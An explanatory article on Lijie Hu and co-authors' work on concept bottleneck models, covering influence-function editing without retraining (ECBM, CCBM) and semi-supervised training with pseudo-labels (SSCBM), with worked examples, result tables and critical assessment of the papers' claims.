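# Lijie Hu's research on editable and semi-supervised concept bottleneck models

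## Concept bottleneck models and what Hu wants from them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts concepts people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the shape of its beak, and then uses only those concepts to predict an answer, such as the bird's species. An ordinary neural network predicts the species directly from pixels, and its intermediate values have no agreed meaning. In a CBM, a person can read the predicted concepts and overwrite any that look wrong. Interest in the design has grown quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about a hundred works, of which two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

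Lijie Hu, an assistant professor of machine learning at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), has worked with co-authors on two obstacles to using concept bottleneck models (CBMs). The first is that correcting a trained CBM normally requires retraining it. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) proposes ECBM, a way to update the model without retraining. The second is that training requires concept labels, which record whether an example has a given concept. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes SSCBM, a method for training when few examples have these labels. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, including Hu, 2026) extends the editing method to new training data under the name CCBM.

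### From photograph to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the architecture in its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Computer-vision researchers were already recognising faces and animals from predicted attributes in 2009, but networks trained end to end soon beat them on accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the approach by taking an existing network, resizing one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and adding a training penalty that pushes each neuron to match its concept.

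Given the pixels $x$ of a photograph of a raven, the concept predictor $g$ produces a concept vector $\hat c = g(x)$, which holds one number for each of $k$ concepts. The label predictor $f$ receives only this vector, not the photograph, and maps it to a score for every species, so the whole model is $\hat y = f(g(x))$. In Hu's editing papers, $f$ is linear, so each species has a fixed weight for each concept, and its score is the weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant.

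Suppose there are three concepts, and $g$ outputs 0.9 for "black wings", 0.9 for "black beak" and 0.2 for "large body". The weights for crow are 2, 2 and 0, which give a score of 3.6. The weights for raven are 2, 2 and 3, with a constant of −1.5, which give a score of 2.7. The model predicts "crow", and a reader can see that this is because the colour concepts add the same amount to both scores and the output for "large body" is low.

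Training uses examples that each consist of a photograph $x_i$, its species $y_i$ and its concept labels $c_i$. There are two losses, one for each half of the model:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_i\sum_j L_C\big(c_{ij},\,g_j(x_i)\big), \qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(y_i,\,f(\hat c_i)\big).$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the label of photograph $i$ for concept $j$, $g_j(x_i)$ is the value that $g$ predicts for it, and $\hat c_i$ is the concept vector that the trained $\hat g$ gives for photograph $i$. The concept loss $L_C$ adds up, over all photographs and all concepts, how far the predicted concepts lie from the labels. The label loss $L_Y$ measures how far the predicted species lies from the true one. Both are cross-entropy losses. For a concept with label $c$ (0 or 1) and predicted probability $\hat c$, the loss is $-[c\log\hat c+(1-c)\log(1-\hat c)]$, which is close to zero when the model is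 confident and right and grows without limit when it is confident and wrong. (The editing papers print the concept loss with label and prediction swapped and without the minus sign, apparently a slip.)

Hu's papers on editing train $g$ first and then fit $f$ to its outputs. Koh and colleagues call this a sequential bottleneck, and compared it with an independent bottleneck, where $f$ learns from the true concept labels, and a joint bottleneck, where one optimisation minimises $L_Y+\lambda L_C$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the concepts. On bird photographs, the sequential model misclassified 24.3% of test images, the independent one 24.0% and the joint one 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network with no concept training. On knee x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis, the bottleneck did not increase the error.

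The joint model scores better on birds, but joint training lets the concept neurons stop matching the concepts they are named after when this improves the final prediction. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ very low on the x-ray task, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. A person who trusted the labels on such a model's neurons and corrected their values would therefore make its predictions worse.

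### Correcting one prediction by hand

Test-time intervention means correcting a wrongly predicted concept value by hand, for one input, and letting the model recompute its answer. In the example above, a birdwatcher who can tell that the bird is large changes 0.2 to 1. The crow's score stays at 3.6, the raven's rises to 5.1, and the answer becomes "raven". The same operation yields "what if" explanations. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the same two birds. If only the model's estimate of size changes, from medium to large, for a black bird with a black beak, the model may switch from crow to raven.

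Koh and colleagues tested how much such corrections help by using a simulated expert, a program that looks up the true concept value. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, accuracy also improved substantially, but only after several corrections, partly because the program chose what to correct at random. Each bird correction covered a whole group of related concepts, such as all the possible wing colours, on the assumption that a person would name the right colour. These results are optimistic, since a simulated expert does not make mistakes.

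In the same experiments, interventions on the x-ray task helped less when $f$ was linear than when it was a small non-linear network, even though the two versions were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. Hu and her co-authors prefer a linear $f$ because a reader can trace each concept's contribution to the answer, but this more readable design may also respond less well to correction.

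The more basic limit is that an intervention repairs only one prediction. It leaves the parameters of $g$ unchanged, so the model will probably predict "medium-sized" again for the next raven photographed from the same distance. Hu and colleagues base their case for editing on this point, writing that after an intervention "the underlying flaws in the concept predictor remain unaddressed".

### The bird dataset

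Most papers in this literature test their methods on the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* how they collected 11,788 images of 200 bird species from the photo site Flickr. They took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online bird identification tool and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to mark them on every image.

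The raw labels are noisy. Each came from a single worker who was not a birding expert, and one worker might call a belly red while another called it "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore set the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labeled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. Later work commonly uses this processed version.

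The vote removes noise but also makes some labels inaccurate for individual photographs. Males and females of one species can differ in plumage, young birds differ from adults, and a branch may hide the wing in question. The vote also makes CUB an odd dataset for studying how much work concept labels take, because once the table of species and attributes exists, anyone who knows the species in a training photograph knows all 112 of its concept labels without further labeling. For the knee x-rays, a radiologist has to read each image, because two patients with the same grade can have different concept labels.

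Accuracy figures on CUB also call for caution. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, the large collection used to pretrain many vision networks. A network pretrained on ImageNet, as the bird models of Koh and colleagues were, may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

### Concepts as vectors

A CBM can only be as accurate as its list of concepts allows. If two species match on every listed concept, $f$ cannot distinguish them, however clear the photograph. In Knab and colleagues' terms, the design assumes that the label is independent of the input once the concepts are known, and an incomplete list breaks that assumption. Adding neurons with no concept attached restores accuracy, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that interventions then have little effect, presumably because $f$ can use the unnamed neurons instead.

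Their own answer is the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For concept $i$ the network computes two vectors from the image: $\hat c_i^+$, which stands for the concept being true, and $\hat c_i^-$, which stands for its being false. A small scoring function reads both and outputs a probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two vectors, starting from the "false" one and going a fraction $\hat p_i$ of the way to the "true" one:

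$$\hat c_i=\hat c_i^-+\hat p_i\big(\hat c_i^+-\hat c_i^-\big).$$

The label predictor takes the concatenated mixed vectors as input. With 112 concepts and vectors of length 16, this input has 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in an ordinary CBM. Training jointly minimises the label loss and the concept loss, which is computed on the probabilities $\hat p_i$.

A person can still intervene on the model's concepts. If the model gives "large body" a probability of 0.1 but the person knows the bird is large, they can set the probability to 1, which changes the mixture $0.1\,\hat c_i^+ + 0.9\,\hat c_i^-$ to $\hat c_i^+$. To make the model respond well to interventions, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly replace a quarter of the predicted probabilities with the true labels during training. The accuracy gains are largest where the concepts are few or incomplete. On a set of celebrity faces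 with 256 classes and only six concepts, the CEM even beat a comparable network trained without concepts by about 5%.

It is less certain what a CEM's concepts contain. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "has white wings" formed two clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for the rest. Within each cluster, birds of the same species also lay close together. The researchers count this as a sign of rich meaning, but it also shows that the vectors carry information about species that the words "white wings" do not cover, a problem known as leakage.

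### Two obstacles, and Hu's aims

Earlier research concentrated on the accuracy gap and the cost of annotation and, according to Lin and colleagues, mostly treated a CBM as finished once it was trained. They and Hu's earlier editing paper list reasons why a trained CBM usually needs further changes. An annotator may have mislabelled a concept. Doctors may want to add a newly discovered risk factor to the model's concepts, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which was found to raise the risk of lung cancer. A patient may exercise a legal right to have personal data deleted. Retraining the model for each change takes a lot of computation when the model is large. The editing papers instead approximate the retrained model using influence functions, which give a first-order estimate of how trained parameters shift when some training data change.

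Hu and colleagues argue that concept annotation usually requires experts, whose time is expensive. They therefore have people label a small share of the examples and fill in the rest with pseudo-labels, which are concept labels that an algorithm predicts. Their argument fits medicine better than CUB, which paid non-experts annotated. Even in medicine, the burden varies. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor who must look at a scan anyway can add a few annotations with modest extra effort, and their x-ray model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match a standard network.

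A concept bottleneck model can do without human concept labels entirely if a language model lists the concepts and a pretrained image-and-text model scores them. Lai, Hu and colleagues had already shown in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) that slight changes to the image or to the wording of the concepts can alter which concepts such a model outputs, and they proposed a more stable version.

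Hu did all of this work with others. She received her doctorate from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in 2025 under Di Wang, who co-authored all these papers. She is a joint first author of the editing paper with Chenyang Ren and Zhengyu Hu, and Wang is its corresponding author. It was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025). She is also a joint first author of the semi-supervised paper, and MBZUAI lists her first among the paper's nine authors. Hongbin Lin, Ren and Juangui Xu are equal first authors of the 2026 extension, and Hu is its corresponding author.

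On her website, Hu sums up her goals in two words, "usable" and "useful". Usable explanation means offering an understanding of models as a service, and that understanding must be faithful, or true to how the model works. Useful explanation means a toolkit that helps improve a model's performance and trustworthiness. She files both concept bottleneck papers under usable explanation, the editing paper as a contribution to "controllability" and the semi-supervised one to "consistency". In her research statement, *Towards Usable and Useful Explainable AI*, Hu discusses safety as an issue for large language models, and names hallucination, jailbreaking, privacy and copyright infringement.

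A CBM only partly meets the demand for faithfulness. When $f$ is linear, its weights show exactly how it computed the answer from the concepts. But whether the number called "large body" really tracks body size depends on $g$ and on the labels used to train it. The ability to correct a model therefore becomes part of explaining it. Lin and colleagues call controllability, the power to change a deployed model's behaviour precisely and without costly retraining, "as critical as interpretability". They argue for it from practical need, and the need seems real. A hospital that can see its model misreading a concept gains little from the explanation if it cannot afford to fix the model.

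## Correcting a trained model without retraining it

ECBM takes a trained model's parameters, estimates how retraining on the corrected data would have changed them, and applies that change in one step. The estimate uses influence functions, which statisticians were using by 1980 to find the data points that most affect a regression. Koh and Percy Liang brought them into machine learning in 2017.

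### How an influence function works

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ for its loss on training example $z_i$. Training ends, ideally, at the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the total loss, where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. If one example $z_m$ now receives a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the gradients add up to $\varepsilon\nabla_\theta\ell(z_m;\hat\theta)$ instead, and the minimum shifts. How far it shifts depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Setting the gradient to zero at the new minimum and keeping only first-order terms gives

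$$\Delta\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z_m;\hat\theta).$$

The more sharply the loss curves, the less a given gradient moves the minimum. Setting $\varepsilon$ to −1 removes the example, and setting it to +1 adds a second copy. Strictly, the formula holds only for tiny $\varepsilon$, so its accuracy depends on how much the changed data contribute to the total loss.

### Correcting single concept labels

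Suppose that the majority vote on CUB has given a photograph of a brown female blackbird the label "black wings". The photograph and the species are fine, and only one concept label is wrong. For such cases Hu and colleagues take out the effect of the wrong label and put in the effect of the right one. If $S_e$ is the set of wrong labels, and $\tilde c_{ij}$ is the corrected label of photograph $i$ for concept $j$, the updated concept predictor is

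$$\bar g=\hat g-H_{\hat g}^{-1}\sum_{(i,j)\in S_e}\Big[\nabla_g L_C\big(\tilde c_{ij},\hat g_j(x_i)\big)-\nabla_g L_C\big(c_{ij},\hat g_j(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The label predictor $f$ needs an update as well, although nobody has changed a species label. It learned its weights from the outputs of the old concept predictor, and those outputs have now shifted. Its own update is

$$\bar f=\hat f-H_{\hat f}^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_f L_Y\big(y_i,\hat f(\bar g(x_i))\big).$$

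This sum runs over the whole training set, because a change in $g$ can alter the concept values of every photograph. Anyone who wants to edit the model must therefore still have its training data.

An invented example with one number per input shows both steps. The concept predictor multiplies the input by a slope $a$, and the label predictor multiplies the result by a slope $b$. The inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the targets are 2, 4 and 6, and the concept labels are 1, 2 and 3.3, where the 3.3 should be 3. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(\text{prediction}-\text{label})^2$, training gives $a=14.9/14=1.064$ and then $b=1.879$. The product of the slopes is 2, so the label predictor compensates for the concept predictor's error and the model predicts all three targets correctly.

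Correcting the third example's label from 3.3 to 3 changes its gradient from −0.321 to 0.579, a difference of 0.9. The Hessian is $1^2+2^2+3^2=14$, so the concept slope falls by $0.9/14=0.064$, to exactly 1. The step is exact because the curvature of a squared loss is the same everywhere and does not depend on the labels.

Correcting the concept alone would worsen the model's prediction for the third input, from 6 to 5.64. In the second step, the gradients at the new concept values add up to −1.691, and the Hessian, which uses the old concept values, is 15.86, so the label slope rises by 0.107, from 1.879 to 1.986. Retraining would raise it to 2, so the edit achieves 88% of the increase that retraining would.

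The result is much worse if the wrong label is 6 instead of 3.3. Training then gives $a=1.643$ and $b=1.217$. The edit again moves the concept slope to exactly 1, but it only raises the label slope to 1.507, 37% of the way to 2. The edited model predicts 4.52 for the third input, which the unedited model got right. The label step is too small because it uses the curvature at the old concept values, which are now far from the new ones. With the cross-entropy loss of a real CBM, curvature also changes with the parameters, so the concept step is not exact either.

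Retraining the label predictor directly is a simple way to fix the error in the label slope, since the predictor is a single linear layer. Hu and colleagues remark in their appendix that this is "more practical and accurate" than approximating it, although their algorithms still use the approximation. For someone using the method, the approximation is useful mainly for the concept predictor, where retraining takes a lot of computation.

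### Removing a whole concept

Sometimes a concept itself needs to be removed. Lin and colleagues mention demographic concepts that turn out to be discriminatory in a model for predicting pandemic risk. Removing a concept changes the number of parameters in the model. On CUB, the last layer of $g$ has 112 rows of weights, one per concept, and a model retrained without one concept has 111. An influence function can only estimate the difference between two sets of parameters of the same size, so it does not work for these two models.

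Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by padding the smaller model with a row of zeros in place of the deleted concept, which makes the output for that concept 0 for every photograph. The padded model has 112 rows again, and its values for the other concepts are unchanged. The method estimates this padded model by taking one step that reduces the loss on the remaining concepts while holding the deleted row at zero. It then updates $f$ for the new inputs, and finally drops the zero row from $g$ and the matching weights from $f$.

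The padding is harmless because $f$ is linear. In the example of the crow and the raven, setting "large body" to 0 gives the raven a score of 2.1, the same score as deleting the concept from the weighted sum. A label predictor that multiplied "large body" by "black wings" would lose both concepts when "large body" was set to 0. The argument covers any predictor that begins with a weighted sum of the concepts, but the proof is for linear ones. The proof also uses the output of the last layer as the concept value. If the model passed that output through a sigmoid, the usual function for producing probabilities, the zero would become 0.5 and add a constant to each score.

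The need to add concepts motivates much of this work, as in the example of the newly discovered risk factor for lung cancer. But Hu and colleagues derive the method only for removal, and state in a footnote that it "can directly extend to concept insertion". Lin and colleagues repeat the footnote. Insertion looks harder than the footnote suggests. When a concept is removed, the final value of its row is known in advance to be zero. A new concept has no trained weights from which to take a small step, and the earlier layers of the network were not trained to detect it. Someone must also label the training examples for it.

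### Removing and adding training examples

When a whole training example has to go, the update for the concept predictor is the basic influence formula with $\varepsilon=-1$. If $G$ is the set of removed examples,

$$\bar g=\hat g+H_{\hat g}^{-1}\sum_{r\in G}\nabla_g L_C\big(c_r,\hat g(x_r)\big).$$

The label predictor has fewer examples, and the remaining ones have new concept values. The method uses a term $A$ to account for the missing examples while holding the concept values fixed, then a term $B$ to correct for the shift in those values.

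The two editing papers give different formulas for $A$. In the theorem and algorithms of Hu and colleagues, $A$ is $H_{\hat f}^{-1}$ times the sum of the gradients of the retained examples. The proof in their appendix and the theorem of Lin and colleagues use the sum over the removed examples instead. The gradients of all examples sum to zero at the trained optimum, so one sum is the negative of the other, and the two formulas move the model in opposite directions.

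A small example shows that the appendix proof and the later paper are correct and that the earlier theorem has the wrong sign. With concept values 1, 2 and 3 and targets 2, 4 and 9, the fitted slope is 2.643, and without the third example it would be 2. Summing over the removed example moves the slope toward 2, to 2.413, while summing over the kept examples moves it away, to 2.872. Hu and colleagues left the error uncorrected in the version published in 2025. The accuracy results don't show which formula the experiments used, because a wrong step might barely affect the score when only 3% of the examples are removed.

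CCBM also covers the opposite case, in which a hospital has new labelled scans and wants the model to learn from them. Lin and colleagues use the same formulas with the signs reversed, so each step lowers the loss on the new examples. They assume the new batch is much smaller than the original training set. The Hessian comes from the original data, so a developer can compute it once and store it.

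### Replacing the Hessian

All these formulas need the inverse of a Hessian. In the invented example, the Hessian was a single number. The concept predictor in the experiments is based on ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, and its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries.

Curvature is a difficulty as well as size. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so at the point where training stops it may curve downwards in some directions and hardly at all in others. The correction divides by the curvature, so it steps the wrong way where the curvature is negative and much too far where it is close to zero. Removing a concept always creates directions with zero curvature, because the loss on the remaining concepts does not depend on the deleted row.

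Hu and colleagues therefore replace the Hessian with $G+\delta I$. $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, which sums the product of each example's gradient with itself and so never has negative curvature. The damping term $\delta I$ adds a small positive number $\delta$ to the curvature in every direction, which guarantees an inverse but makes every step a little too short. In the invented example, a damping of 1 would turn 14 into 15 and bring the concept slope to 1.004 instead of 1.

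The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so the method approximates it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. It then approximates each block by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the block. One of the larger layers of ResNet-18 has 2.4 million weights, so its block would have over 5 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 21 million in total. The eigenvalue correction then recomputes the strength of the curvature in each direction from the actual gradients, which reduces the error from the factoring.

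### Comparison with retraining

Hu and colleagues tested ECBM against full retraining on the knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), on CUB, and on CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of celebrities. For CelebA they used 32 facial attributes as concepts and 8 as labels. They also ran a version that applies the formulas with the plain Hessian. To test label correction, they changed one concept label in each of a randomly chosen 3% of the examples, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and the time each update took on one consumer graphics card.

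| Dataset | Retraining | ECBM | Plain Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays (OAI) | 0.8825 in 297.77 min | 0.8808 in 2.36 min | 0.8639 in 4.63 min |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.7971 in 85.56 min | 0.7963 in 0.65 min | 0.7699 in 1.33 min |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.3827 in 304.71 min | 0.3845 in 2.49 min | 0.3561 in 5.54 min |

ECBM scores within 0.002 of retraining on all three datasets, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. When concepts or examples are removed, the largest gap is 0.005. Every method, including retraining, scores low on CelebA, so there ECBM only preserves the performance of a weak model.

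Every ECBM update in the comparison took less than 1% of the time for retraining. Hu and colleagues write that ECBM needs "approximately 22-30%" of that time, and they kept the sentence in the published version even though it contradicts their own table. Lin and colleagues replaced it with a speedup of more than 100 times on the x-rays, which matches the numbers. Retraining took only about five hours on the x-rays and under an hour and a half on the birds, so a hospital that corrects its model twice a year could retrain it each time. The saving matters more for frequent corrections or much larger models, but the experiments did not include a larger model.

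The accuracy results are weaker evidence than they look, because the edits were so small. Changing one of 112 labels on 3% of the bird photographs affects about one concept label in 3,700. An unedited model, which the table omits, would probably score almost the same as a retrained one. The close match therefore shows that an ECBM update does not damage the model, but not that it makes the intended correction. Two models with the same F1 score can also be wrong about different birds.

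Larger edits are more informative. On CUB, Hu and colleagues changed or removed up to 10% of the examples, and ECBM generally scored about 0.0025 below retraining. When they removed between 2 and 20 concepts, the gap was sometimes larger. They tested the correction more directly by adding errors and then fixing them.

Lin and colleagues added Derm7pt, a set of 1,011 skin images for diagnosing melanoma, and tested adding data by holding back 10% of the training examples and putting them in later. On the x-rays, CCBM scored 0.8806 after the addition and took 2.51 minutes, while retraining scored 0.8801 and took 323.83 minutes. On the skin images, CCBM scored 0.7831 and retraining scored 0.7850. For label correction on CUB, their table gives a score of 0.7918, but their text repeats the earlier paper's 0.7963. The lower score would widen the gap to retraining from 0.0008 to 0.0053, which is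 still within the variation between runs.

Neither comparison includes briefly continuing to train the existing model on the corrected data, which a practitioner would probably try first. If that took ten minutes and gave the same score, there would be much less reason to use influence functions.

### Whether influence functions can be trusted in deep networks

The main objection to influence functions comes from *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), in which Basu, Pope and Feizi found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. It is reasonable to expect this, because the derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum with a well-behaved Hessian, which is rarely true of deep networks. Deep networks also have many minima, so retraining from scratch may end in a different one, whereas an influence function can only describe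 a small move from the current one. Hu and colleagues cite the paper as an example of influence functions applied to image classification, but do not discuss its criticism.

Hu and colleagues' own results partly support the criticism. With the plain Hessian, label correction leaves the model 0.019 below retraining on the x-rays and 0.027 below on the birds, although the edits are tiny. They suggest that the Hessian may be close to singular, which would make its inverse unstable. The damped EK-FAC version removes almost all of this loss, and the 2026 results of Lin and colleagues show the same pattern on the skin images. This is evidence that damping prevents the worst failures, at least for networks of this size. But damping also makes the updates smaller, and a method that barely changed the model would do well on these tests too.

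Hu and colleagues also offer a theoretical answer, in the form of bounds on the distance between the edited concept predictor and the retrained one. For corrected labels, the bound is

$$\|\hat g_e-\bar g\|\le\frac{C_H C_L^2}{2(\sigma'+\delta)^3}+\frac{C_L}{\sigma'+\delta}+\frac{C_L}{\sigma+\delta}.$$

Here $\hat g_e$ is the retrained predictor, $C_L$ is the size of the gradient from the wrong labels, and $C_H$ limits how fast the curvature can change. The smallest curvature is $\sigma$ before the correction and $\sigma'$ after it. The bound shrinks as the damping $\delta$ increases, and it grows with the size of the edit, as in the invented example.

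The theorem offers little reassurance about real models, however. Its proof assumes a convex loss, but according to the same paper, the loss of a CBM is not convex. It also covers only the concept predictor, not the errors that carry over into the label predictor. Even where its assumptions hold, the bound is very loose. The first two terms alone limit the distance between the retrained predictor and the unedited one, so the guarantee for the edited model is weaker than the one for the unedited model. The theorem therefore does not show that editing brings a model any closer to the retrained one, and the case for ECBM has to rest on the experiments.

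## Training with only a few concept labels

The editing methods assume that every training example has concept labels. SSCBM is meant for datasets where every training image has a class label, such as the bird's species, but only a few also have concept labels. CUB has 4,796 training images, so giving 10% of them concept labels means annotating about 480, or two or three per species. Hu and colleagues consider this more realistic than having no concept labels, because an expert can usually annotate a small sample at a reasonable cost.

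### How SSCBM fills in the missing labels

SSCBM builds on the concept embedding model, so it represents each concept as a vector and computes the probability that the concept is present. On images with concept labels, the concept loss $L_C$ compares these probabilities with the labels, as in ordinary training. The label loss $L_Y$ applies to every image because every image has a class label.

For an image without concept labels, the method makes a pseudo-label from the labelled images that look most like it. An image encoder turns each photograph into a list of features, and the distance $d$ between two photographs is one minus the cosine similarity of their features. The method finds the $r$ nearest labelled images and averages their concept labels $c_j$, giving closer images more weight:

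$$\hat c_{\text{img}}=\sum_{j=1}^{r}w_j\,c_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{1/d_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{r}1/d_l}.$$

Suppose the three nearest labelled birds are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and their labels for "black wings" are 1, 0 and 1. The inverse distances are 10, 5 and 2.5, which sum to 17.5, so the pseudo-label is $(10+2.5)/17.5$, or about 0.71. The experiments use only two neighbours. The search covers labelled images of every class, so a sparrow can receive the concept labels of a different species that looks similar in the photograph.

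Hu and colleagues found that training on these neighbour labels alone gave acceptable accuracy, but that the predicted concepts often had little to do with the matching parts of the image. They therefore compute another pseudo-label from the image itself. The encoder divides the image into a grid of regions and produces a feature vector $V_{pq}$ for each. The cosine similarity between a concept's vector $\hat c_i$ and each region's vector gives a heatmap for that concept, and the average over all $P\times Q$ regions gives a score:

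$$s_i=\frac{1}{PQ}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\hat c_i\cdot V_{pq}}{\|\hat c_i\|\,\|V_{pq}\|}.$$

If the score exceeds a threshold, set to 0.6 in the experiments, the heatmap label $\hat c_{\text{align}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$ is the cross-entropy between the neighbour label and the heatmap label, and it penalises the model when they disagree. The total loss is

$$L=L_Y+\lambda_1L_C+\lambda_2L_{\text{align}},$$

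with $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$ in the experiments.

Two details of this design are puzzling. A small change in a score of 0.3 leaves the heatmap label at 0, so the thresholded label provides no gradient for improving the concept vectors. The code presumably uses the score itself or a smooth substitute, but Hu and colleagues do not explain this step. Averaging also seems poorly suited to concepts that occupy a small part of the image. If a beak fills 5 of 100 regions, and the similarity is 0.9 in those regions and 0.1 elsewhere, its score is 0.14 and its heatmap label is 0. To pass the threshold, the beak's vector would have to be similar to most regions of the image, and so would not locate the beak.

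### Results with a tenth of the labels

Hu and colleagues tested SSCBM on CUB and three other datasets. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, WBCatt has 10,298 microscope images of five types of white blood cell, and Derm7pt is the set of skin images also used in the CCBM experiments. The table gives concept accuracy and then task accuracy, in per cent. Its last column shows results for a CEM trained on the neighbour labels without the alignment loss.

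| Dataset | CEM, all concept labels | SSCBM, 10% | CEM with neighbour labels, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 96.39 / 79.82 | 90.88 / 67.67 | 84.03 / 63.12 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 95.91 / 87.00 | 96.48 / 89.77 | 69.96 / 85.48 |
| Blood cells (WBCatt) | 95.33 / 99.71 | 93.98 / 99.68 | 72.25 / 99.29 |
| Skin (Derm7pt) | 77.15 / 75.85 | 73.67 / 70.09 | 72.23 / 66.33 |

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues say that missing labels lower concept accuracy by an average of 2.44 points and task accuracy by 3.93 points, compared with the best fully supervised baseline. The concept figure matches the comparison with the CEM, but the task figure does not follow from their results, which give an average loss of 3.79 points against the CEM and 4.22 against the better baseline on each dataset. The change in task accuracy also varies widely between datasets, with a fall of 12 points on CUB and almost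 6 on the skin images, but a rise of nearly 3 on AwA2.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts Worth Having* that only 20% of the concept labels on CUB are positive. A program that always answered "no" would therefore have a concept accuracy of 80%, getting about 22 of the 112 concepts wrong for each bird. SSCBM gets about 10 wrong, and the fully supervised CEM about 4.

SSCBM has the highest concept accuracy among the methods that learn from the same few labels, but Hu and colleagues' claim that it "outperforms all baselines" does not hold for task accuracy. On CUB, the label-free CBM, which uses concepts listed by GPT-3 and needs no concept labels, classifies 74.31% of the birds correctly, while SSCBM reaches 70.07% even with 20% of the labels. On AwA2, SSCBM reaches 89.77%, below both LaBo, another method with GPT-3 concepts (93.73%), and an ordinary CBM trained on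 neighbour labels (91.03%). Nobody can compare the concept accuracy of the GPT-3-based models with SSCBM's, because the datasets have no labels for the concepts GPT-3 generates. Someone who needs a particular list of clinical concepts may still prefer SSCBM.

### What each pseudo-label contributes

In an ablation, Hu and colleagues removed each of the two kinds of pseudo-label in turn and compared the remaining one directly with the model's predicted concepts. Without the heatmap label, concept accuracy on CUB falls from 90.88% to 80.60%. It stays between 80.6% and 80.9% however many images have labels, about the same as a program that always answers "no". The model still identifies the species correctly 64.69% of the time, so it has apparently learned to recognise birds through its concept vectors without learning much about the concepts.

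The neighbour label contributes less than Hu and colleagues suggest when they call both kinds "indispensable". Removing it on CUB raises concept accuracy slightly, to 91.02%, and lowers task accuracy from 67.67% to 67.28%. It helps when labels are scarcer or the dataset is smaller. With one labelled image per species, removing it lowers task accuracy on CUB by almost 7 points. With 10% of the labels on the skin images, removing it lowers concept accuracy by 3.6 points and task accuracy by 2.8.

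The ablation omits the simplest alternative, training on the few concept labels and all the class labels without pseudo-labels. *Concept-Consistent Semi-Supervised Learning for Concept Bottleneck Models*, an anonymous paper from 2026, tests this baseline alongside its own method, FixCBM. On CUB with 10% of the labels, the baseline reaches 90.65% on concepts and 69.38% on species, compared with 90.05% and 66.78% for SSCBM, which the same researchers reran. The training settings may differ in ways that favour the baseline, but the result casts doubt on whether SSCBM's pseudo-labels help on CUB.

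### Datasets where the class determines the concepts

CUB and AwA2 are poor tests of learning from few concept labels because all images of a class share the same concept labels. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) confirm in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that earlier CBM and CEM experiments used the majority-vote version of CUB. SSCBM follows the CEM setup with the same 112 attributes. AwA2 provides one set of 85 attribute values for each kind of animal.

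One labelled image per class therefore fixes the labels of all the others. One could copy the labels from 200 annotated birds to the remaining 4,596 without error, then train an ordinary CEM with full supervision. Hu and colleagues did not include this baseline, but by their own figures it would reach 96.39% on concepts and 79.82% on species. SSCBM reaches 88.99% and 66.72% from the same 200 birds. On AwA2, copying from 50 images would give a CEM 95.91% on concepts, compared with 85.05% for SSCBM, though SSCBM is 2 points better at naming the animal.

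Sharing labels within a class also changes what concept accuracy measures. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues compared the shared labels with each photograph's original annotations and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, 2026). A model that reported exactly what each annotator saw would score about 82%, so a score of 90.88% depends partly on recognising the species and predicting its typical features.

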